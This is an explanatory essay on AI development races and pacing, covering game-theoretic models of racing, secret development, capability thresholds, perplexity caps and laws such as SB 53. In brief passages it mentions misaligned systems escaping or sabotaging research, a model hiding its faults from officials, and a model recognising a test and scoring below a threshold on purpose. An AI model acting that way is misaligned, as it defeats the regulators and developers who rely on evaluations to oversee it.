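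Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about profit. Each can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. A disaster can't happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk grows as the firm gets further above. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

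Until then, a firm with capability $A_i$ and a rival with capability $A_j$ earns

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}.$$

Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and falls with its rival's at the smaller rate $\beta$, so both gain if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate $r$.

Two equally capable firms at the threshold can race, developing at full speed forever, or pace, advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises. In the paper's worked example, with its abstract period set to ten years, a firm's full-speed development raises its profit by 20% a year, while its rival's full-speed development lowers that profit by 10% a year. The discount rate is 30%, and the threshold rises at half of full speed.

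If both firms slow to half speed, each gives up half of its 10% net growth, or 5% a year, but they avoid the risk of disaster. Slowing is therefore better for both if that risk exceeds 5% a year. A firm that slows alone gives up half of its own 20% growth, or 10% a year, because its rival's development continues to hurt it as before. In general, the cutoff is $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ for slowing together and $(1-g)\alpha$ for slowing alone, where $g$ is the reduced speed as a fraction of full speed, $\alpha$ is a firm's growth from its own development, and $\beta$ is its loss from its rival's.

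| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | What can last | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing | Either firm would gain by breaking away from a joint pace |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | Slowing down pays only if the rival eventually paces too |
| Above 10% | Only pacing | The leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does |

(If the risk grows as the firms move further above the threshold, the paper replaces it with the constant risk that would make racing equally profitable.)

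In the top row, two firms that face a 4% risk every year will race, even though this gives them a 55% chance of disaster within 20 years. They count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

In the middle row, a simple threat can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces until either one races, and then races forever. Faster safety research also helps, because the firms then give up less by waiting for it. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 5%, and the two firms with a 4% risk could keep pacing together.

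### Why the leader lets its rival catch up

Suppose the risk is 9% a year and one firm, exactly at the threshold, is a year of development ahead. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows to the threshold's speed while its rival develops at full speed and catches up after two years, and then the two firms pace together. The rival's full-speed development is harmless in the model because only the most capable firm's technology creates danger.

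The leader's options are worth the following, in years of its current profit:

| The leader's choice | What the rival does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Catches up, then paces | 3.70 |
| Race | Races forever | 3.45 |
| Slow down until level, then race | Races forever | 3.40 |

The second and third values come from the paper, and the first follows from its formulas. The leader gives up its lead because doing so ends the race. If the rival would never slow down, giving up the lead would bring only two years of safety, so the leader does better to race from the start.

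In this example, a leader more than about 2.9 years ahead would rather race forever than wait for its rival, because the wait would be too long. A leader far above the threshold would also rather race, because its existing technology would remain dangerous throughout the pause. A careful leader therefore has the best chance of starting a joint slowdown when its lead is small and its models are not much more capable than safety research can handle.

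### What hidden models change

A firm can secretly move faster than the joint pace if its rival sees only the models it has deployed. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, the model is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor risk.

In the example, a firm that secretly returns to full speed gains half a year of extra development for every year before its rival finds out. The rival can then return to full speed too, but it cannot close the gap because both firms are developing at the same rate. The longer the cheating goes undetected, the larger this permanent lead and the greater the temptation to cheat.

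A joint pace can survive much more secrecy when the risk is higher. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 9% a year, pacing can last if the lag is no longer than about six years. At 6% a year, the limit is about ten and a half months. Below 5%, pacing can't last however short the lag is, and above 10%, it can last however long the lag is.

So firms may benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR that works inside the company. The exact limits mean little for a real AI lineage, though. An AI that is helping to build its successor inside the company may already be dangerous, which should make secret racing less attractive than in the theoretical model. But it also speeds up research, which should make secret racing more attractive. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

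### When news of a stop travels slowly

In *Racing to Ruin*, a paper from two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that can stop developing new technology only if they stop permanently. In their model, danger comes from developing new technology, not from using existing technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where the growing risk outweighs what a firm could gain by continuing alone. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

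This reasoning can fail when news arrives late. The firm that stops first stands still while its rival continues to improve, and the danger lasts until the rival finds out. Let $\lambda$ be the yearly risk from development. If profits follow the same formula as before and the risk is constant and greater than $\alpha$, a race without end becomes self-sustaining when the average delay is longer than

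$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha}.$$

With the earlier profit figures and a risk of 25% a year, this is 2.5 years. Both firms would prefer to stop at once, but neither wants to go first if it expects the other to continue. If news arrives faster than that, every race ends, but it may continue for a while because each firm still hopes to stop second.

Faster news does not always help when a firm fears that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. In another of the paper's examples, each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being rational. Two rational firms can still agree to stop together if news takes three periods to arrive on average. If it takes one period, they cannot, because each would rather keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped, so neither does. If it takes half a period, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can count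 on a rational rival to respond quickly.

An AI developer that pauses can resume, and then the limit on the race no longer holds. If danger persists after development ends, Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm's decision to stop depends on how fast the risk is growing relative to its current level. With the same profit figures, a firm facing a background risk of 5% a year would stop once another year of development added 7 percentage points to that risk, while a firm facing 25% would stop only once it added 11. Firms already in great danger keep racing because they have less future profit to protect.

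### The hurdle for one more month

Gan asks how much safety a laboratory must gain before it will accept another month of delay. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each of $N$ laboratories chooses what fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys them all. If they survive, each has a base value $B$, and one also wins a commercial prize $\Pi$. A month's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$.

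Let $V$ be the amount by which a month's delay at every laboratory reduces the total hazard. A total hazard of $H$ means that the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$, so if $V$ is 1%, the month lowers $H$ by 0.01. Suppose the laboratories are level and one of them delays by a month on its own:

1. It reduces the total hazard by only $V/N$, since its models account for one $N$th of the danger.
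2. Its reward arrives a month later, which costs it a fraction $r$ of its value.
3. Its chance of winning the prize falls by $\kappa\frac{1}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$. Relative to the $\Pi/N + B$ that it expects to receive, this costs it $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi+NB)$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The laboratory accepts the delay if the first effect is at least as large as the other two together. Multiplying by $N$ gives

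$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Under a common rule, all the laboratories wait together. The hazard falls by the full $V$, and no laboratory's chance of winning the prize changes, so the rule should require another month of waiting whenever $V \ge r$.

Gan sets $N=3$, $r=0.25\%$ a month, $\kappa=0.075$ and $\pi=0.5$. The hurdle is then 0.25% under a common rule and about 8.3% for a racing laboratory, 33 times as high. If a month's delay would cut the hazard by 5%, a common rule would require it, but a laboratory on its own would refuse because it would get a third of the benefit, about 1.7%, and lose 2.75%.

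### Racing compared with a common rule

The next figures describe a scenario, not estimates of what will happen. Gan takes the two starting points, an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| | Hurdle per month | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
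| Three laboratories race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it creates, but the prize still rewards speed | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize does not reward speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Cutting research to 0.06% of compute delays AI by less than the size of the cut suggests. Halving research, for example, delays arrival only from 18 to 22.1 months. This is partly because research has diminishing returns. In the model, half as much compute still produces about 71% as much research, so with a fixed stock of chips the takeoff would last 25.5 months. Compute also doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so a slower laboratory does more of its research with a larger stock.

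After 69 months, the laboratory's stock of compute is about 2,900 times its original size, so 0.06% of it is more than all the compute the laboratory had at the beginning. It is hard to see who would pay for this growth if models improved so slowly. In practice, a shared rule might need much less severe limits on research, because chip purchases would slow down too.

A shorter delay would also help. If the rule could postpone arrival by at most 12 months, the best choice would be spending 7.7% of compute on research, which would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

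### What one laboratory can do alone

Gan then holds one laboratory to a lower research share and lets the other two respond. The last column shows the restrained laboratory's chance of winning the prize, calculated from the model's formulas. It is 33% when all three race.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if a common rule imposed the same share | Restrained laboratory's chance of the prize |
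|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

In each case, one laboratory's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what the common rule would. Most of this effect comes from the laboratory's own models. At 0.06%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61% even if the rivals didn't react, and their reaction lowers it by only another four points.

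The most severe restraint nearly eliminates the laboratory's chance of leading, as the argument against careful developers implies. But by Gan's formula for a laboratory's payoff, a moderate restraint that holds research at 10% would reduce the expected payoff by only about 2%, because a better chance of surviving almost makes up for a worse chance of winning the prize. Holding research at 0.06% would reduce it by about a fifth.

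A voluntary promise by all three to adopt the low share would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again. The White House accord of September 2026 asks companies for safety controls but does not limit their speed, and Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before for the same reason.

### Publishing every discovery

Even without a common rule, open publication could remove the incentive to race. In Gan's ideal version, every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so all of them work at one shared frontier. Nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer improves anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory's research also advances the whole industry, bringing everyone's arrival forward and raising everyone's danger in the same proportion. The hurdle falls to $r$, as it does under a common rule.

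This is compatible with the earlier result that a leader takes more risks when its rival copies part of its lead. Partial copying brings the rivals closer together but leaves a prize to win, while complete and immediate publication leaves nothing to win by being faster. Real publication would be closer to partial copying. A laboratory that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and any research it kept private would give it a reason to speed up. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the published findings.

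### What the numbers depend on

Gan assumed that racing laboratories would spend half of their compute on capability research and chose $\kappa$ to produce that result, so the 8.3% hurdle does not measure how strongly laboratories compete. The results depend just as much on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

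Slowing down works in the model because AI becomes safer with time. Gan assumes that a year of safety research, at 5% of compute, cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. That figure is also fitted to a judgement in the AI Futures Project's example. If developers learned nothing about safety over time, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow development. Gan also assumes that half of this learning happens even if no compute is set aside for safety. A developer that slows down without doing its own safety research therefore still benefits, but a year cuts the later danger only to about 60%.

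Three simplifications affect the comparison as well:

- The laboratories serve customers with their remaining compute, but this revenue does not count in their payoffs. Including it could make slow research less costly to them.
- They cannot choose how much to spend on safety. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%, they respond by using all their remaining compute for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe in the race falls only to 54%.
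- The danger ends when the takeoff does. If the most capable systems remained dangerous afterwards, the 6% figure would be too low, but the safety knowledge gained by waiting would also be worth more.

### Whether rivals answer restraint with restraint

According to UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. They suggest that a cautious government project could have the same effect on private developers.

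In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down slightly can make its rivals speed up. When one laboratory slows down, each rival has a better chance of winning the prize. This gives the rival more to lose in a catastrophe, but it can also make each month of speed more valuable, because fewer serious competitors remain. With two laboratories, the rival always slows down. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times a laboratory's base value, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times the base value, so with three laboratories, a slight slowdown gets no response and only a large one makes the rivals more careful.

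In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival first responds to a leader's restraint by speeding up. Whether it slows down after catching up depends on how great the danger is and, when the danger is moderate, on what each firm expects of the other. The same restraint can therefore lead both firms to keep to a slower pace, or it can just lose the leader its lead. A developer might influence those expectations by announcing that, once its rivals have caught up, it will stay slow only as long as they do too, provided they can see whether it keeps its word.

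The models also differ on whose restraint matters. Gan assumes that each laboratory's AI systems add to the danger, so even the laboratory in last place makes the world safer by slowing down. That seems right for misaligned systems that could escape or sabotage research, since a system can do either without being the most capable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all the danger comes from the most capable firm. If the main threat is an ability that no earlier system has had, a careful developer in second place does not reduce risk by slowing down. It may do more good by catching up, because the leader has no reason to wait for a rival that is too far behind.

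## Agreements, rules and laws on a common pace

In the models above, laboratories that race each other would often all do better under a common rule. Premise 6 includes the claim that they will never get one, or that it won't last. Developers and governments have four instruments for setting a common pace, and each affects a careful developer's disadvantage differently:

- A one-sided pledge is a promise to slow down whatever rivals do. The developer bears the whole disadvantage unless others choose to follow.
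- A conditional pledge is a promise to slow down if rivals do the same. The developer loses no ground, but it keeps racing until they join.
- A voluntary industry agreement is a set of matching promises with no legal penalty. The disadvantage disappears while everyone complies and returns when someone cheats.
- A binding law penalises developers that break a common rule. It removes the disadvantage against the rivals it covers, provided officials can detect violations, but not against anyone else.

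### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats careful development as a collective action problem. Many companies would prefer lower risks, but competition gives each a reason to hurry. Cooperation is more likely if companies trust each other, and if they all gain a lot by cooperating and all lose a lot by failing to. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating when others don't and gains little by cheating.

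An example with invented payoffs shows how these five factors interact:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 10 | 2 |
| Developer races | 8 | 5 |

If the developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability $p$, slowing down is the better choice when

$$10p + 2(1-p) > 8p + 5(1-p),$$

which means $p$ must be above 60%. This is the trust it needs. If slowing down together were worth 12 instead of 10, or racing alone 6 instead of 8, the developer would need only 43%. If slowing down alone were worth 4, or a joint race only 3, it would need 33%.

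But if racing alone were worth 11, a developer would gain by racing even if it were certain that its rival would slow down, so trust would not be enough. A legal penalty could still persuade it to slow down. With a guaranteed penalty of 4, racing is worth 7 against a rival that slows down and 1 against one that races, so slowing down is better in both cases. If officials catch only half of all violations, the expected penalty is 2, and the developer again needs to trust its rival, this time believing there is at least a 50% chance that it will slow down.

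Askell and colleagues add that moving first may be worth less than people assume, because a company that enters later can build on the leader's research and knows more about the market and regulations. They analyze the more pessimistic case, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Both leading laboratories account for their rivals' behaviour in their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. The policy used to include a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped it in a February 2026 rewrite. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

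In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Some clauses let a developer relax its standards when a rival does. They limit how far a careful developer can fall behind, but they also allow the least careful developer at the frontier to weaken everyone else's safeguards.

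A conditional pledge to slow down is more useful, but only if the condition is realistic. An earlier Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed it as one that "never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. If a developer had five rivals and each had an independent 80% chance of joining, all five would join only 33% of the time. A pledge that depended on just the two closest rivals would have its condition met 64% of the time. Narrower pledges like this could support a joint slowdown among the leaders, although the developers left out would gain ground.

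### Promises made alone

In November, Anthropic unilaterally delayed pretraining by at least six weeks and announced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on capabilities research. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Tech Trenches points out that safety work is exempt from the wait and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

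The best reply is that one company's promise can change what others do. Amodei says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. When Amodei committed Anthropic in September to hosting outside evaluators with employee-like access, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

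However, a delay burdens a developer much more than evaluators do, and rivals have been slower to match one. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call in September but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If companies withheld models but continued their research, a lineage whose unreleased models work on their successors could advance as fast as before.

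### From an open letter to a White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) links his proposal to a July 2026 open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". He argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers would have learned little about alignment from them. Current models do both well enough to be worth studying, so extra time is now more valuable.

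His plan has three steps. Laboratories would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express reports that he wants companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and does not limit the pace of development, so signatories can comply fully while still competing on speed.

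The accord could still help with trust, one of the five factors, if auditors' findings showed each company what the others were doing. Altman has also suggested using it to discuss a common measure of progress. But InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei, who welcomed the accord, thinks a single company that abandons its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

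### Five principles for a federal law

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI summarises its five principles:

1. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
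3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model could not help develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds until their safeguards had improved to match.

The waiting period directly addresses research feedback. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so, as with Anthropic's 14-day version, they would lose more time the more the new model would speed up their work. The rule therefore slows development most when feedback is strongest.

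Over Häggström's six generations, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the real delay would be about half that. That shorter delay is less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for, unless an agency extends the waits or the capability thresholds cause further delays.

A law of this kind would remove only part of a careful developer's disadvantage if the developer does more than the law requires. Suppose it spends 40 days checking each generation and its rival spends 10. A legal minimum of 30 days would reduce the difference from 30 days to 10.

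Amodei gives no values for the capability thresholds. An earlier draft, which Politico obtained, based its standard on harm. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it threatened more than \$1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Officials would have had to predict such harm, which is especially hard if a model hides its faults.

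### The laws so far

Existing American laws concern transparency more than speed. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes the main ones. California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, requires developers with over \$500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York has similar disclosure rules, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

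thezvi sees a weakness in rules of this kind. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, which he takes as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and another that it actually follows. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling developer would find hard to game.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would set national requirements for testing and auditing. The version introduced in July would have barred states from adding new obligations on matters such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined changes that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her revisions would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Such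 an order might delay a model, but it wouldn't limit the pace of all developers.

How often legislators can update a rule matters as much as how strict it is. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, objects to a proposal that would stop states from acting for three years. If task horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow about 500-fold in that time.

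Some bills are stricter. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI because they think slowing AI development is not enough.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump opposes a slowdown. If he vetoed a speed limit and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

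### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

A limit on pace needs a measurable quantity, and OpenAI proposed one in November. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people. It appeared on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can monitor the model, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have improved.

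Altman and Brockman want to base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gave to the $i$th token before seeing it. The average loss over $N$ tokens, also called log-perplexity, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

and the perplexity is $e^L$. A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 has a loss of about 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5. It is as uncertain as if it had to choose among two and a half equally likely tokens each time.

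Pachocki proposed this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on 22 November, eight days before Altman and Brockman took it up. He argues that training better predictors is the process behind most advances in AI. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He wants laboratories to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor models better. He has not proposed a value or date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

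The scores are hard to compare across laboratories, partly because each uses its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, the models score 0.80 and 0.89 per token. This difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Laboratories could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

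Differences in data are a harder problem, which Pachocki acknowledges. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which it could hardly share with competitors. A model trained on similar code would also have an advantage. An independent evaluator could keep a common test set secret, but laboratories would still have to agree on what belongs in it.

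Perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If a cap had the same effect on closed models, a year's normal progress would take about 23 months, or 16 to 34 months across the confidence interval. Ivanov isn't sure the effect would be the same, because laboratories might put more effort into later training once pretraining could no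 longer improve their models.

A fixed cap on training compute has a different weakness, which is that it allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a model that needs $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations today will need only $10^{26}$ in a year, and a cap set between those figures would no longer block it. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, but a model that recognises a test could deliberately score below the threshold. A combination of measures would be harder to evade than any one of them, but also harder to agree on.

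### Checking that everyone complies

Laboratories also need to know whether their rivals are keeping to the limit. OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would supply the information about rivals. Banks already have supervisors working among their employees.

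To enforce a waiting period, evaluators would need to see which model did which research and judge whether that research was safety work. To enforce a perplexity limit, they would need to test unannounced models. Both require a lot of access, and thezvi reports that the laboratories have not granted all the access they promised because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest the same conflict.

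Checking whether a laboratory has kept to a shared rule could reveal its methods to rivals. An evaluator could reduce this risk by reporting only whether the laboratory had complied, though rivals would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing the evidence. Every serious competitor would need to admit evaluators, because evaluating one laboratory does not reassure it about the others.

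### Whether competitors may lawfully agree

American competition law forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival laboratories agreed to delay their models, a court might see a cartel restricting supply, and safety concerns may not excuse the agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public.

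Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises laboratories on this problem. An agreement on how to test models is probably easier to defend than one on when to release them. A public pledge to slow down if others do also carries some risk, since it could look like an invitation to collude.

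Competition law makes it harder for AI companies to agree on a voluntary speed limit, but it doesn't prevent a binding limit set by law. Companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other, and they may generally lobby for such a law together. A company can also pledge to limit its own speed, because a one-sided pledge involves no agreement.

### China and open-weight developers

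The most common objection to a binding American limit is that China would take the lead. InfoCom reports that Trump has cited this danger in arguing for lighter rules. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most. If a perplexity cap cut American progress to 52% of its normal pace and Chinese developers continued at full speed, a six-month lead would last about a year and a twelve-month lead about two years.

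Amodei proposes slowing China down as well. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access to data centres from there, and act more firmly against distillation and the theft of model weights. American laboratories could then be more careful and still stay ahead. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on copying American advances, they may also slow down without being forced to.

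However, these measures could make it harder to get China to accept a common rule. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold China back.

As a first step towards cooperation, the two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. Neither measure limits the pace of development. The hotline might still help with the shared downside in Askell and colleagues' list, because each government would learn sooner about accidents that could also happen in its own country.

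Open-weight models raise a similar problem within a country's own market. If a rule capped the capability of closed models but left out open-weight developers, open models, which are only a few months behind, could soon pass the cap. An American law could bind American companies that release or host such models, but it couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

### Who gains from a limit

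Another objection is that pacing protects the companies that ask for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, worries more about the regulator. In comments quoted by Freedom Bunker, he argues that regulation would let laboratories with armies of lawyers write the rules and keep newcomers out, and complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut a model down.

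Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one and would keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with it. These measures give some protection if an agency is too lenient, but none if it blocks a model without good reason.

Whether a limit protects incumbents depends on its form. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some index and a challenger scores 92. If neither may gain more than 7 points a year, the leader can stay 8 points ahead. If neither may go above 105 until safeguards improve, the challenger can catch up. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier also mainly slows the leader. Amodei's thresholds and waiting period would therefore help a challenger close the gap. This is the best answer to the charge that he wants to lock in Anthropic's position.

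Compliance costs, by contrast, favor large developers. If testing a model costs \$25 million, the rough guess mentioned earlier, it adds 0.1% to the cost of a \$25 billion training run but 5% to that of a \$500 million one. A government could remove this advantage without weakening the limit by paying for the tests itself.
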